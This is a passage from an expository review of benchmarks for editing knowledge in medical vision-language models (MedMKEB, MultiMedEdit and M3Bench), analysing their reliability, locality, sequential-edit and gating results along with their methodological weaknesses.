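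The edits succeeded in text up to about 92% of the time, but the best overall score for images was 18.5%. These figures come from different models and sets of edits, so the gap is clearer within a single case. On facts about relations, such as a person's occupation, one editor changed OmniGen2's text answers 91.9% of the time and its images 13.2% of the time. The text test was also easier because it checked only the first token of the new answer, while the image had to show the new fact clearly enough for the checking model to detect it.

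Gao and colleagues found that an edit can be large enough to change the next word and still barely alter the signal that reaches the image generator. When the edited models wrote out the relevant fact before drawing the image, the best result for the Ovis-U1 model rose from 9.7% to 28.3%, and every other combination of model and editor improved at least slightly.

Venhoff and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked models to describe the pictured thing before answering. Pixtral-12B went from 36% to 48% correct, which closed the gap with its language model, and LLaVA-1.5-13B went from 28% to 37%. The smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is the same size as LLaVA-Med, fell from 19% to 18%.

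## The first medical benchmarks and their results

Most of the evidence on whether an edit changes recognition comes from pictures of flags, actors and musical instruments. MedMKEB and MultiMedEdit used medical images. Both appeared as preprints in August 2025 and in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026.

The conference versions differ little from the preprints. Xu and colleagues report the same MedMKEB scores, but now list the source of their questions as the GMAI-MMBench collection instead of OmniMedVQA. The numbers of questions and images are unchanged, so they probably corrected the description and kept the data. They also dropped a table of costs. MultiMedEdit is now called MultiMedBench.

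### What MedMKEB tests

MedMKEB has 6,987 questions with answers, and 13,060 images. MRI accounts for 21.4% of the questions, endoscopy for 19.0% and CT for 16.5%. Xu and colleagues set aside 4,490 questions for the methods that need training and tested on the other 2,497.

In one example, a box on a chest X-ray marks a pulmonary nodule, a small round spot in the lung. The edit changes the model's answer to "pleural effusion", or fluid around the lung. These tests follow:

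| Test | What the model receives | Answer that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Text generality | The same X-ray, with the question reworded | Pleural effusion |
| Image generality | Another image of a nodule, with the same question | Pleural effusion |
| Text locality | A question about complications of mumps | Its answer before the edit |
| Image locality | A heart scan, with a question about the imaging technique | Its answer before the edit |
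| Portability, one step | The same X-ray, with a question about a possible complication | Collapsed lung |
| Portability, two steps | The same X-ray, with a question about treating that complication | Removing the air with a needle |

The benchmark has 1,776 portability questions with one step, 802 with two and 110 with three. Another 721 questions test robustness to misleading wording. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the reworded, follow-on and misleading questions, and three medical experts reviewed the whole set and corrected any unreasonable questions.

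### Single edits to medical models

For the three general-purpose models in the study, the edited model gave the new answer more than 97% of the time in 17 of 18 combinations of model and method. Results for the medical models were much less predictable. Each cell below gives the scores for BioMed-Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, in that order, rounded to whole percentages.

| Method | Reliability | Text-only answers kept | Answers about other images kept |
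|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 100 / 95 / 100 | 46 / 9 / 34 | 32 / 3 / 36 |
| Fine-tuning, visual side | 100 / 69 / 94 | 1 / 100 / 98 | 1 / 3 / 43 |
| Knowledge Editor | 60 / 100 / not run | 40 / 79 / not run | 29 / 3 / not run |
| MEND | 100 / 98 / 100 | 99 / 94 / 98 | 93 / 57 / 87 |
| SERAC | 36 / 63 / 57 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 19 / 28 / 11 |
| IKE | 100 / 8 / 100 | 61 / 38 / 60 | 16 / 23 / 17 |

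MEND did best overall, with reliability between 97.6% and 99.97%. It still changed 43% of LLaVA-Med's answers about other images, and every other method changed at least 57% of such answers on every medical model. These locality images come from medical research articles, so the edits damaged answers in the models' own field.

The table shows that fine-tuning the visual side of BioMed-Qwen2-VL preserved only 1% of its answers to questions without images. This is hard to explain, because those questions should bypass that part of the model. The text questions may have come with a placeholder image. Xu and colleagues also edited the last layer of the vision encoder in this model, whereas they edited the projectors in LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, and they set the learning rate 20 times as high. The result is therefore weak evidence about editing the visual side in general.

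The high reliability scores also call for some caution. Xu and colleagues used EasyEdit, a common software library for editing, and don't say how the models generated their answers. Some editing libraries use teacher forcing, as EC-Bench does. This method feeds the model the expected answer one token at a time, so a model that would have got the first word wrong still continues from the correct one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that reliability fell for every method it tested when models had to write answers unaided, and fell most for the weakest methods. Zhu and colleagues wrote their own scoring code for M3Bench to avoid this problem. If MedMKEB's scores rely on teacher forcing, they overstate how reliable the edits would be for a doctor using the model.

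Image generality was almost the same as reliability for nearly every method. MEND scored between 97.2% and 99.99%, but these scores are not strong evidence that edits carry over to other patients. The test pairs the edited question with another image of the same thing, so a model that gave the edited answer for any image would pass. Ruling this out would require pairing the edited question with images that show something else. MedMKEB's image-locality test changes both the question and the image, so it can't detect this failure. Han and colleagues found the failure on everyday photographs, where a model edited with MEND usually gave the edited answer for random images.

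### Why some methods failed

Xu and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor results on medical models but didn't test any of them, and their own data is evidence against some of these explanations.

IKE puts the new answer in the prompt, but LLaVA-Med gave that answer only 7.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the general-purpose LLaVA. Xu and colleagues suggest that medical fine-tuning weakened LLaVA-Med's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. This could be true of LLaVA-Med, but it doesn't hold for medical models in general, because IKE scored 99.8% on BioMed-Qwen2-VL and 99.95% on HuatuoGPT-Vision. A simple way to check the explanation for LLaVA-Med would be to put plain facts in its prompt and ask it to repeat them.

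SERAC's reliability ranged from 36.0% to 63.5% on the three medical models, compared with at least 99.65% on the general-purpose models. Xu and colleagues relate this gap to the ability of the second model, which SERAC uses to answer in-scope questions. The second model's size alone can't explain the gap, because SERAC reached 99.9% on the general-purpose BLIP-2 with a second model of only 125 million parameters, but 63.5% on LLaVA-Med with Vicuna-7B, which has more than 50 times as many. The second model may have trained poorly on the medical models' image features, or the scope classifier may have missed the edited questions, but nobody has distinguished between these possibilities.

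Xu and colleagues blame the damage to answers about other images on methods that change the language model without also adjusting the visual part. But MEND, which edited only the last language layer of LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, preserved far more of these answers than fine-tuning the projector did. Changing both parts together might still help, but no method in this experiment does so.

They also suggest that medical models overfit to their training data and so generalise less well. That is plausible for LLaVA-Med, which did worst with several methods. But it doesn't explain why Knowledge Editor reached 99.9% on LLaVA-Med and only 59.7% on BioMed-Qwen2-VL.

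### Consequences of the edit

Portability was low throughout, ranging from 1.3% to 42.4% in the main results for medical models. The preprint's appendix has a more useful comparison because it includes the unedited models and separates the questions by number of steps. Each cell gives the percentages correct for one-, two- and three-step questions.

| Method | BioMed-Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-Med | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
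|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.2 / 28.2 / 24.6 | 8.8 / 1.4 / 8.3 | 22.5 / 27.5 / 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 16.3 / 5.3 / 8.8 | 23.5 / 4.4 / 2.1 | 18.7 / 6.0 / 7.5 |
| MEND | 21.2 / 25.2 / 21.6 | 16.2 / 1.5 / 7.7 | 20.4 / 29.0 / 27.8 |
| IKE | 48.3 / 41.7 / 33.1 | Not reported | 42.4 / 46.5 / 39.1 |

The correct answers to these questions follow from the false answer that the edit installs, so an unedited model has no basis for giving them. Two of the three models still scored above 20% without editing. They may have guessed from the wording of the questions, or received partial credit for words that happened to match.

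Compared with that baseline, MEND's edits had almost no effect beyond the edited question. On one-step questions, two models scored slightly lower after MEND's edits than with no edit, even though both gave the new answer to the edited question more than 99.9% of the time. Fine-tuning the last layer cut BioMed-Qwen2-VL's score on two-step questions from 28.2% to 5.3%, perhaps because the model repeated the edited answer whatever the question was.

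IKE clearly beat the baseline on the two models where it worked. IKE puts the new answer in the prompt as text, so the model can use it to answer the follow-on question. The three-step scores are based on only 110 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Some figures in the appendix also conflict with the main results. MEND's portability on LLaVA-Med is 16.2% in the main results, the same as its one-step score in the appendix, which suggests that the main figures cover one-step questions. But SERAC's two scores on the same model differ, with 8.8% in one place and 32.1% in the other. Small differences between methods are therefore not very reliable.

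### Misleading questions

Xu and colleagues call their misleading questions "prompt injection attacks", a term that usually refers to hidden instructions meant to take control of a model. Their questions are milder, such as what disease a CT scan shows "according to the latest WHO guideline" or what condition the image "might possibly" suggest. Another includes the detail that the patient's blood pressure was 120/80.

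Most methods that had installed the edit well also passed this test. Fine-tuning the last layer scored between 90.8% and 99.3% on the medical models, and MEND between 89.6% and 95.6%. Most of the low scores came from methods that had already failed on the plain question, such as SERAC. Knowledge Editor on BioMed-Qwen2-VL was an exception, scoring 59.7% on the edited question but only 4.2% on the misleading ones.

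A high score isn't always desirable. One type of misleading question adds symptoms, such as chest pain and a high fever in a question about an X-ray. A doctor would consider those symptoms, and they could justify a different diagnosis. A model that always repeats the edited answer will pass this test even though it ignores the patient's history.

### Many edits, and what each one costs

Xu and colleagues tested sequential editing by rechecking edits after 10, 20, 50 and 100 further edits. The table shows how often the model still gave the edited answer.

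| Model and method | Single edit | After 10 more | After 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMed-Qwen2-VL, last language layer | 100% | 62.8% | 51.7% |
| BioMed-Qwen2-VL, visual side | 100% | 59.7% | 49.1% |
| BioMed-Qwen2-VL, SERAC | 36.0% | 31.8% | 30.2% |
| LLaVA-Med, last language layer | 94.5% | 55.2% | 45.6% |
| LLaVA-Med, visual side | 68.7% | 16.8% | 8.3% |
| LLaVA-Med, SERAC | 63.5% | 54.2% | 54.4% |

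With fine-tuning, most of the loss came within the first ten edits. Huang and colleagues had found the same pattern on the general-purpose Qwen-VL, where the score for fine-tuning the language model fell from 96.3% to 61.5% after ten more edits and to 49.1% after a hundred. A hospital that used fine-tuning to correct its model once a week would run into this problem in less than three months.

SERAC's scores were stable because it stores each edit separately, but they were low. Its side effects also grew on LLaVA-Med, where the share of answers about other images that stayed unchanged fell from 28.3% to 3.7% after ten more edits.

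The sequential editing test omits MEND, the best method for single edits, so MedMKEB can't show whether MEND's advantage would last beyond a single correction. Xu and colleagues don't explain the omission. They left out Knowledge Editor and IKE because, in their view, both need the edit in the input at test time, which they consider impractical. They also report no sequential results for HuatuoGPT-Vision.

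The preprint's cost figures come from one A800 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. These are the averages for each edit:

| Method | LLaVA-Med | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| IKE | 3.0 s, 22 GB | 1.8 s, 35 GB |
| Knowledge Editor | 3.7 s, 62 GB | Ran out of memory |
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 12.6 s, 52 GB | 16.2 s, 47 GB |
| MEND | 13.7 s, 55 GB | 9.9 s, 57 GB |
| Fine-tuning, visual side | 18.7 s, 48 GB | 25.8 s, 59 GB |
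| SERAC | 27.2 s, 75 GB | 43.3 s, 79 GB |

These times would matter little to a hospital that makes a few corrections a week. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because most of these methods need a data-centre processor. SERAC's time is puzzling because the method makes an edit just by saving it. The figure must include other work. MEND and SERAC also need tens of thousands of training steps before the first edit.

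### What MultiMedEdit tests

*MultiMedBench* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the published version of MultiMedEdit, has two groups of test questions. The 1,355 understanding questions concern one or a few images and ask, for instance, where a lesion is or what it looks like. The 1,396 reasoning questions require the model to compare several images, such as different views of the same body part or scans taken over time. MedMKEB has no such multi-image test.

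The edits install true answers, which avoids the problems of MedMKEB's false ones, but the tests are narrower. The generality test uses only reworded questions, with no new images, so the benchmark can't measure whether a correction carries over to images from another patient. DeepSeek-V3 reworded the questions, and three graduate-level annotators checked a random 20% of the rewordings.

Wen and colleagues tested four methods: a correction in the prompt, LoRA, GRACE and WISE. They used the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-Vision and two general-purpose models, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, both built on the language model Qwen2-7B. They confined all edits to the language part of each model and froze the vision encoders. This makes the methods easier to compare, but the study provides no evidence about correcting a fault in the encoder.

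Each cell gives reliability and then generality, as percentages:

| Method | Questions | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Understanding | 97.5 / 95.7 | 88.7 / 53.8 | 1.7 / 2.4 |
| Prompt | Reasoning | 94.1 / 92.3 | 39.0 / 49.4 | 9.5 / 26.9 |
| WISE | Understanding | 50.6 / 51.2 | 52.6 / 45.9 | 89.2 / 81.6 |
| WISE | Reasoning | 40.0 / 38.2 | 46.0 / 42.5 | 75.5 / 69.6 |
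| LoRA | Understanding | 45.5 / 44.6 | 18.5 / 17.6 | 90.3 / 88.7 |
| LoRA | Reasoning | 31.0 / 32.1 | 8.7 / 7.9 | 81.5 / 77.9 |
| GRACE | Understanding | 91.7 / 43.0 | 88.3 / 16.2 | 54.2 / 0.1 |
| GRACE | Reasoning | 28.7 / 29.7 | 99.6 / 7.0 | 52.9 / 2.2 |

### Memorising an answer without learning it

After editing with GRACE, Qwen2-VL correctly answered 99.6% of the 1,396 edited reasoning questions. It answered only 7.0% correctly when the questions were reworded, although the images and correct answers were the same. Wen and colleagues say that such edits "resemble memorization rather than knowledge integration".

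Rewording the question probably moved the input outside the stored key's radius, so GRACE's gate did not apply the edit and the model gave its old answer. Wen and colleagues also suggest that GRACE's edits act as "shortcuts in the inference chain" on reasoning questions, but they did not test this. Either way, a doctor would get the old mistake unless they phrased the question exactly as in the edit request.

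### The missing baseline

Wen and colleagues report no scores for the unedited models. They chose questions that another model had answered incorrectly, so the models they edited may have answered some of them correctly before editing. Without a baseline, a reliability of 45.5% could mean that LoRA corrected many answers or hardly any.

GRACE offers a rough substitute. If its gate stayed closed for most reworded questions, its generality scores approximate what the unedited models would have scored. LoRA's scores on the two general-purpose models are remarkably close to them:

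| Model and questions | GRACE, reworded questions | LoRA, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, understanding | 43.0% | 44.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, reasoning | 29.7% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2-VL, understanding | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, reasoning | 7.0% | 7.9% |

LoRA may therefore have changed almost nothing in these two models, which would explain why it preserved at least 99.5% of their unrelated answers despite having no gate. On HuatuoGPT-Vision, where LoRA clearly installed the corrections, it preserved between 95.3% and 97.9%. Wen and colleagues attribute LoRA's failure on Qwen2-VL to the model's architecture, but weak training settings would produce the same numbers.

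By the same reasoning, the scoring of HuatuoGPT-Vision may be faulty. GRACE's 0.1% on reworded understanding questions is one correct answer out of 1,355. The example questions have lettered options, so random guessing should score far higher. The model may have answered in a form that the scoring did not accept. If so, the 1.7% for a correction in the prompt is also unreliable, and LoRA and WISE may have done well partly because they trained the model to answer in the expected form.

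In all three models, WISE and LoRA scored 7 to 14 points lower in reliability on reasoning questions than on understanding questions. Wen and colleagues conclude that these methods struggle with complex inputs. That could well be right, but the gap could also have other causes, because the two groups of questions come mainly from different datasets and the unedited models may have answered fewer of the reasoning questions correctly.

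### Locality without medical questions

On unrelated questions, WISE and GRACE scored 100% with every model, and the prompt method kept between 74% and 84% of the answers. These scores provide very little evidence of medical safety, because a gate can pass by telling medical questions from very different ones, such as a text question about who won the first Nobel Prize in physics or an image question about what wood some kitchen cabinets are made of. In a hospital, the gate would have to tell one CT scan from another.

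The prompt method's losses are more informative, because they show that a correction about a scan can change the answer to an unrelated question, such as one about a kitchen. MedMKEB's medical locality questions are a better test for the other methods, but Xu and colleagues didn't test LoRA, GRACE or WISE. The two studies share only one approach, putting the correction in the prompt, and they differ in the details of how they do it.

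Wen and colleagues describe a case in which LLaVA-OneVision linked a scan to disease of the large blood vessels. After a successful edit with WISE, it chose metabolic syndrome, which fits the enlarged, fatty liver on the scan. They take this as a sign that the model reasoned better about the image, although the edit changed only the language part. The edit had trained the model to give that answer to that question, so the case shows only that the edit worked. Asking the same question about a scan with a healthy liver would have been a better test.

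### Up to 1,000 edits

Wen and colleagues also made up to 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2-VL, testing it after 50, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. With WISE, GRACE and LoRA, reliability and generality rose and fell unpredictably rather than declining steadily. GRACE's reliability jumped at 750 edits and then collapsed. All three methods preserved nearly all the answers to unrelated general-knowledge questions.

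The prompt method's results stayed level, as expected, since earlier corrections do not change the model. Its locality stayed at about 75% to 80%.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the order of the edits matters and that models forget earlier ones. The erratic scores are consistent with both conclusions, but testing them directly would require making the same 1,000 edits in several orders. Without such a test, GRACE's jump at 750 edits might also be explained by the particular questions in that batch.

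In tests on LLaVA-OneVision and HuatuoGPT-Vision, LoRA and WISE took the longest per edit, GRACE was in between, and the prompt method was fastest. LoRA used the most memory. WISE and GRACE needed more memory for reasoning questions, which come with several images, while the prompt method's memory use barely changed.

On this basis, Wen and colleagues call the prompt method "the most practical choice for scalable deployment". It certainly uses the fewest resources, but it also changed many unrelated answers. With this method, the only medical model in the study gave the corrected answer less than 10% of the time.

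## Tests against clinical variation, and why results disagree

MedMKEB and MultiMedEdit leave open whether a correction made on one patient's scan carries over to the other patients it should apply to, without affecting the rest. Zhu and colleagues built M3Bench, released in July 2026, to test this. It has 16,276 questions about 1,398 images: 696 X-rays, 312 CT scans, 248 MRI scans and 142 images of other kinds. Every edit corrects a mistake the model actually made.

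### The ten tests

| Test | What the model receives after the edit |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited image and question |
| Image generality | Another patient's image with the same finding, and the same question |
| Image locality | An unrelated image with the same question |
| Text generality | The edited image with four rewordings of the question |
| Text locality | A different question about the same image or disease |
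| Scan-type generality and locality (two tests) | The same disease on another type of scan |
| Composition generality | An image that shows the edited finding together with others |
| Composition locality | The edited image, with a question about another finding in it |
| Temporality | The same patient's later image |

As before, generality scores are fix rates, and locality scores are 1 minus the flip rate. The rewordings include a paraphrase, an abbreviation or synonym, a different form of question, and a version in the clipped style of a clinical note.

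To find suitable images, Zhu and colleagues had a language model reduce each question and answer to a short fact about the finding, the body part and the type of scan. They merged the facts about each image into a profile, which let them search for images that matched in one respect and differed in another.

In the composition-generality test, 660 of the 1,000 edits concern brain swelling, so it provides less evidence about chest X-rays than its size suggests. The scan-type tests have only 113 edits. Zhu and colleagues also describe text locality in one place as other questions about the same image and in another as questions about other images of the same disease.

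### One edit, then 200

Zhu and colleagues tested MEND, LoRA, GRACE and BalancEdit on four medical models, first with single edits and then with 200 edits in a row. The table shows the scores for LLaVA-Med, out of a best possible 1.00. Each cell gives the score for single edits, then the score after 200.

| Test | LoRA | BalancEdit | GRACE | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 1.00 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.26 / 0.11 |
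| Image generality | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.43 | 0.29 / 0.12 |
| Image locality | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.59 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.18 |
| Text generality | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.33 / 0.27 |
| Text locality | 0.65 / 0.03 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.47 / 0.33 | 0.52 / 0.14 |
| Scan-type generality | 0.22 / 0.55 | 0.05 / 0.37 | 0.01 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| Scan-type locality | 0.95 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.70 | 0.93 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.61 |
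| Composition generality | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.31 / 0.23 | 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.17 / 0.04 |
| Composition locality | 0.29 / 0.35 | 0.29 / 0.47 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.07 / 0.02 |
| Temporality | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.48 |

The most alarming result is the drop in LoRA's text locality on LLaVA-Med, from 0.65 to 0.03 after 200 edits. The edited model gave wrong answers to 97% of the other questions that it used to answer correctly. Its reliability was still 0.96, so a hospital that rechecked only the corrected cases would think the editing had succeeded. LoRA's text locality also fell to between 0.07 and 0.11 on the other three medical models.

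Composition locality, the preservation of right answers about other findings in the same image, was poor even after a single edit. When MEND or GRACE corrected LLaVA-Med's answer about one finding, a right answer about another nearly always became wrong. With LoRA and BalancEdit, this happened about seven times in ten.

Some scores unexpectedly improved with more edits. For example, LoRA's scan-type generality rose from 0.22 to 0.55. Two hundred corrections amount to a small training set, so a test question may have benefited from corrections made for other questions as well as its own.

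Zhu and colleagues combine the ten scores with a harmonic mean, which punishes a very low score on any one test:

overall = 10 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₁₀)

Over 200 edits on LLaVA-Med, LoRA's text locality fell from 0.65 to 0.03, leaving its overall score at 0.21. The score would have been 0.59 if text locality had stayed at 0.65.

| Model | LoRA | BalancEdit | GRACE | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
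| LLaVA-Med | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.28 / 0.46 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 |
| BioMed-Qwen2-VL | 0.50 / 0.36 | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.19 / 0.23 | 0.17 / 0.14 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, 7B | 0.53 / 0.30 | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.23 / 0.25 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, 34B | 0.47 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.22 / 0.23 |

LoRA ranked first on every model for single edits, and BalancEdit ranked first on every model after 200 edits. Zhu and colleagues call BalancEdit the most well-rounded method, which is fair only for long sequences of edits. The overall score can also mislead. BalancEdit's overall score on LLaVA-Med rose from 0.28 to 0.46 even though eight of its ten separate scores fell, because scan-type generality rose from only 0.05.

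The decline doesn't wait for the 200th edit. On the smaller HuatuoGPT-Vision, Zhu and colleagues also stopped at 50 and 100:

| Number of edits | LoRA, reliability | LoRA, text locality | BalancEdit, reliability | BalancEdit, text locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

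BalancEdit's reliability fell by about a quarter in the first 50 edits and more slowly after that. LoRA kept getting worse, and its text locality collapsed between the 100th and 200th edits.

### The follow-up visit

The temporality test covers 43 diseases and uses pairs of X-rays from the same patient. The model is edited to correct its answer about the earlier X-ray, then tested on the corresponding question about the later one. The score is 1 minus the share of edits that introduce an error in the answer about the later X-ray.

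Single edits to the medical models all scored between 0.42 and 0.66, so an edit about one X-ray led to a wrong answer about the next in at least a third of cases. The false report of consolidation on a healthy film, described earlier, is one of these errors.

GRACE had the highest temporality on all four models, but this may partly reflect how few edits took hold. It installed only 57% to 73% of the corrections, and an edit that fails is less likely to cause errors later. MEND's result on LLaVA-Med is harder to explain. It corrected about a quarter of the model's mistakes, yet its temporality score implies errors on 47% of the follow-up images. Its edits may have garbled answers without correcting them, or the score may include some mistakes that the model would have made anyway.

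### Why medical embeddings crowd together

Zhu and colleagues explain these failures by the shape of the space in which the models represent images and questions. As the opening section reported, medical embeddings have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. A second measure, the mean resultant length, gives the same picture. It scales N embeddings to length 1, averages them and takes the length of the average:

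R = ‖(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N‖

If the embeddings point in all directions, they cancel out and R is near 0. If they all point the same way, R is 1. Squaring R gives the average cosine similarity over all pairs (including each embedding with itself, which hardly matters when N is large). Zhu and colleagues found an R of about 0.9, so the average cosine similarity was about 0.81.

This is called the cone effect because the arrows fit inside a narrow cone. Medical training makes the cone narrower. On a mixture of two datasets, R was 0.839 for the general-purpose Gemma and 0.890 for its medical version, MedGemma. LLaVA-Med's R was 0.892, 0.065 higher than LLaVA's, which corresponds to a rise in average similarity from about 0.68 to 0.80.

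In such a space, a correction aimed at one disease can disturb many close neighbours. Zhu and colleagues support this with tests on two general-purpose models, Qwen3.5-2B and Janus-Pro-7B. After sequential edits, BalancEdit's overall score was 0.53 and 0.49 on these models, compared with 0.39 to 0.46 on the medical ones. But none of the tested medical models was built from either of these two, so the difference could have other causes. Editing LLaVA and LLaVA-Med with the same corrections would be a fairer comparison.

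Problems arise when a patient who needs the correction is no closer to the stored case than a patient who doesn't. A narrow cone alone need not cause this. If every distance shrank by the same factor, a smaller radius would work just as well as before.

### One radius, two mistakes

For two embeddings of length 1, the straight-line distance follows directly from the cosine similarity:

distance² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

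Unit-length embeddings at right angles are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. At the medical average cosine similarity of 0.8, the distance is √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so a gate with a radius of 0.65 would open for an average pair of medical inputs, whatever they showed.

Suppose the stored correction concerns fluid around the left lung, and three new X-rays arrive. The similarities here are invented but typical of a crowded space.

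| New X-ray | Similarity to the stored case | Distance | Radius 0.50 | Radius 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid only | 0.90 | 0.45 | Opens | Opens |
| No fluid | 0.84 | 0.57 | Stays closed | Opens wrongly |
| Fluid and an enlarged heart | 0.83 | 0.58 | Wrongly stays closed | Opens |

The smaller radius excludes a true match, and the larger one includes an unrelated patient. No radius gets all three patients right, because the healthy patient is slightly closer to the stored case than the patient with two findings is.

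Some evidence suggests that real cases overlap in this way. Zhu and colleagues compared patients who had one of four chest findings (collapsed lung, fluid, enlarged heart and partial collapse of lung tissue) with patients who had several. Before editing, the two groups' embeddings were thoroughly mixed. After edits that used only patients with one finding, LoRA brought the groups' average embeddings closer together, while BalancEdit often pushed them apart. This fits the composition-generality scores on LLaVA-Med after single edits, which were 0.63 for LoRA and 0.31 for BalancEdit.

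### Choosing the radius

BalancEdit calculates each radius from a setting, α, and the same α produces very different gates in different models. Zhu and colleagues counted how often unrelated images with the edited question opened a gate:

| α | LLaVA-Med | BioMed-Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 32% |
| 0.02 | 11% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 35% | 96% |
| 0.08 | 63% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 97% | 100% |

For their main results, Zhu and colleagues used 0.20 for LLaVA-Med and 0.08 for BioMed-Qwen2-VL. At those settings, 97% and 98% of the unrelated images, respectively, opened a gate in this experiment. Closed gates can therefore explain little of BalancEdit's locality on these models. Any remaining protection must have come mostly from the edited layers, which still compute their output from the new image.

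A radius can also be too small. With α at 0.01, hardly any image of another patient with the same finding opened a gate in LLaVA-Med, and the model scored 0.37 on image generality, compared with 0.72 when α was 0.20. (The 0.37 is probably plain accuracy and not a fix rate, since a closed gate can't fix anything.) BioMed-Qwen2-VL had its best score, 0.45, with α at 0.08, and dropped to 0.33 when α was 0.10.

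A large radius also makes more corrections share a stored copy of the layer. On the smaller HuatuoGPT-Vision, 200 edits had these results:

| α | Separate copies of the layer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 131 | 93.0% |
| 0.02 | 70 | 70.5% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 68.5% |
| 0.10 | 3 | 49.5% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 46.5% |

Zhu and colleagues call this memory collapse. They compared the gradients of edits that shared a copy and found that about half the pairs pointed in opposing directions, so one correction tended to undo another. The gate opened for the edited questions at every setting, which rules out missed matches as the cause.

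The main results for this model used α = 0.05, where reliability was far below the 93% reached at 0.01. Zhu and colleagues chose the value that worked best across the whole benchmark. A hospital would have no such benchmark for its own scanners and patients, so it would have to guess α or build one. Choosing α by benchmark performance also makes BalancEdit's scores somewhat optimistic.

### Drift in topics that nobody edited

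Edits about the brain and lungs also shifted LoRA's representations of the abdomen and heart, whereas the same edits with BalancEdit moved almost nothing except the brain and lung averages. In a separate check, the researchers trained LoRA 100 times and mapped where the model's answers changed. The changes covered a broad region that extended into neighbouring topics.

This is good evidence that LoRA's effects spread, but weaker evidence that crowding causes the damage to answers. The plots show only two dimensions out of thousands, and an average can move without changing any answers.

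One pattern in the scores also fits the geometric account badly. If the main problem were that images of different diseases lie close together, LoRA should do worst on unrelated images with the same question. But its image locality on LLaVA-Med rose from 0.40 to 0.46 over 200 edits, while its text locality, which tests changed questions, fell to 0.03. A model trained 200 times on short clinical answers may have forgotten how to answer other kinds of question, and might say "Yes" when asked which organ a scan shows. Reading a sample of the wrong answers would show whether this happened.

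### A hybrid, and which parts to edit

Zhu and colleagues combined LoRA, which carries corrections over well, with BalancEdit's gate in a method called BELoRA. It keeps BalancEdit's stored keys and radii, but each key switches on a set of LoRA adapters instead of a copied layer. Because the adapters are small, one edit can change many layers and parts outside the language model.

They tried nine versions on the smaller HuatuoGPT-Vision. The overall scores were:

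| Parts edited | Late layers | Late and middle layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Language model and projector | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Language model, projector and vision encoder | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

All nine scored higher than BalancEdit (0.39) and LoRA (0.30) after 200 edits on this model, but they did not beat LoRA's 0.53 for single edits. Adding the projector to the late layers helped a little, and adding the vision encoder brought no consistent gain.

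Editing more layers improved reliability but made corrections carry over less well to patients with several findings. When BELoRA changed only the language model, editing all layers instead of just the late ones raised reliability from 0.68 to 0.93 but lowered composition generality from 0.42 to 0.16.

The hybrid did badly on follow-up visits. Its temporality scores were between 0.25 and 0.32, about half of what BalancEdit (0.60) and LoRA (0.57) scored after 200 edits. For a hospital that scans the same patients repeatedly, this weakness could easily outweigh its better overall score.

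Every version in the comparison edited the language model, which can produce the right answer without relying on the encoder. The comparison therefore also doesn't show that the encoder is the wrong place to repair a visual mistake. A version that edited only the encoder would have tested whether the model can learn to recognize the finding in the image.

### MEND at 97.6% and at 0.26

In MedMKEB, MEND installed the new answer in LLaVA-Med 97.6% of the time. In M3Bench, the same method on a model of the same name had a reliability of 0.26. Both figures are for single edits and come from asking the edited question about the edited image.

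That last point rules out one explanation. The benchmarks use very different questions to look for side effects, but those questions can't affect reliability. They do help explain why the other scores differ:

| MEND on LLaVA-Med, single edits | MedMKEB | M3Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Image generality | 97.2%, on another image of the same thing | 0.29, on another patient with the same finding |
| Text locality | 93.7%, on questions without an image | 0.52, on other questions about the same image or disease |
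| Image locality | 57.0%, on unrelated questions about other medical images | 0.39, on the edited question about unrelated images |

The two benchmarks measure "text locality" very differently. M3Bench's formula is more forgiving because it ignores changes to answers that were already wrong, yet its scores are lower. Han and colleagues had warned that random or dissimilar test inputs make edits look better than they are.

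### How the scorer reads the answer

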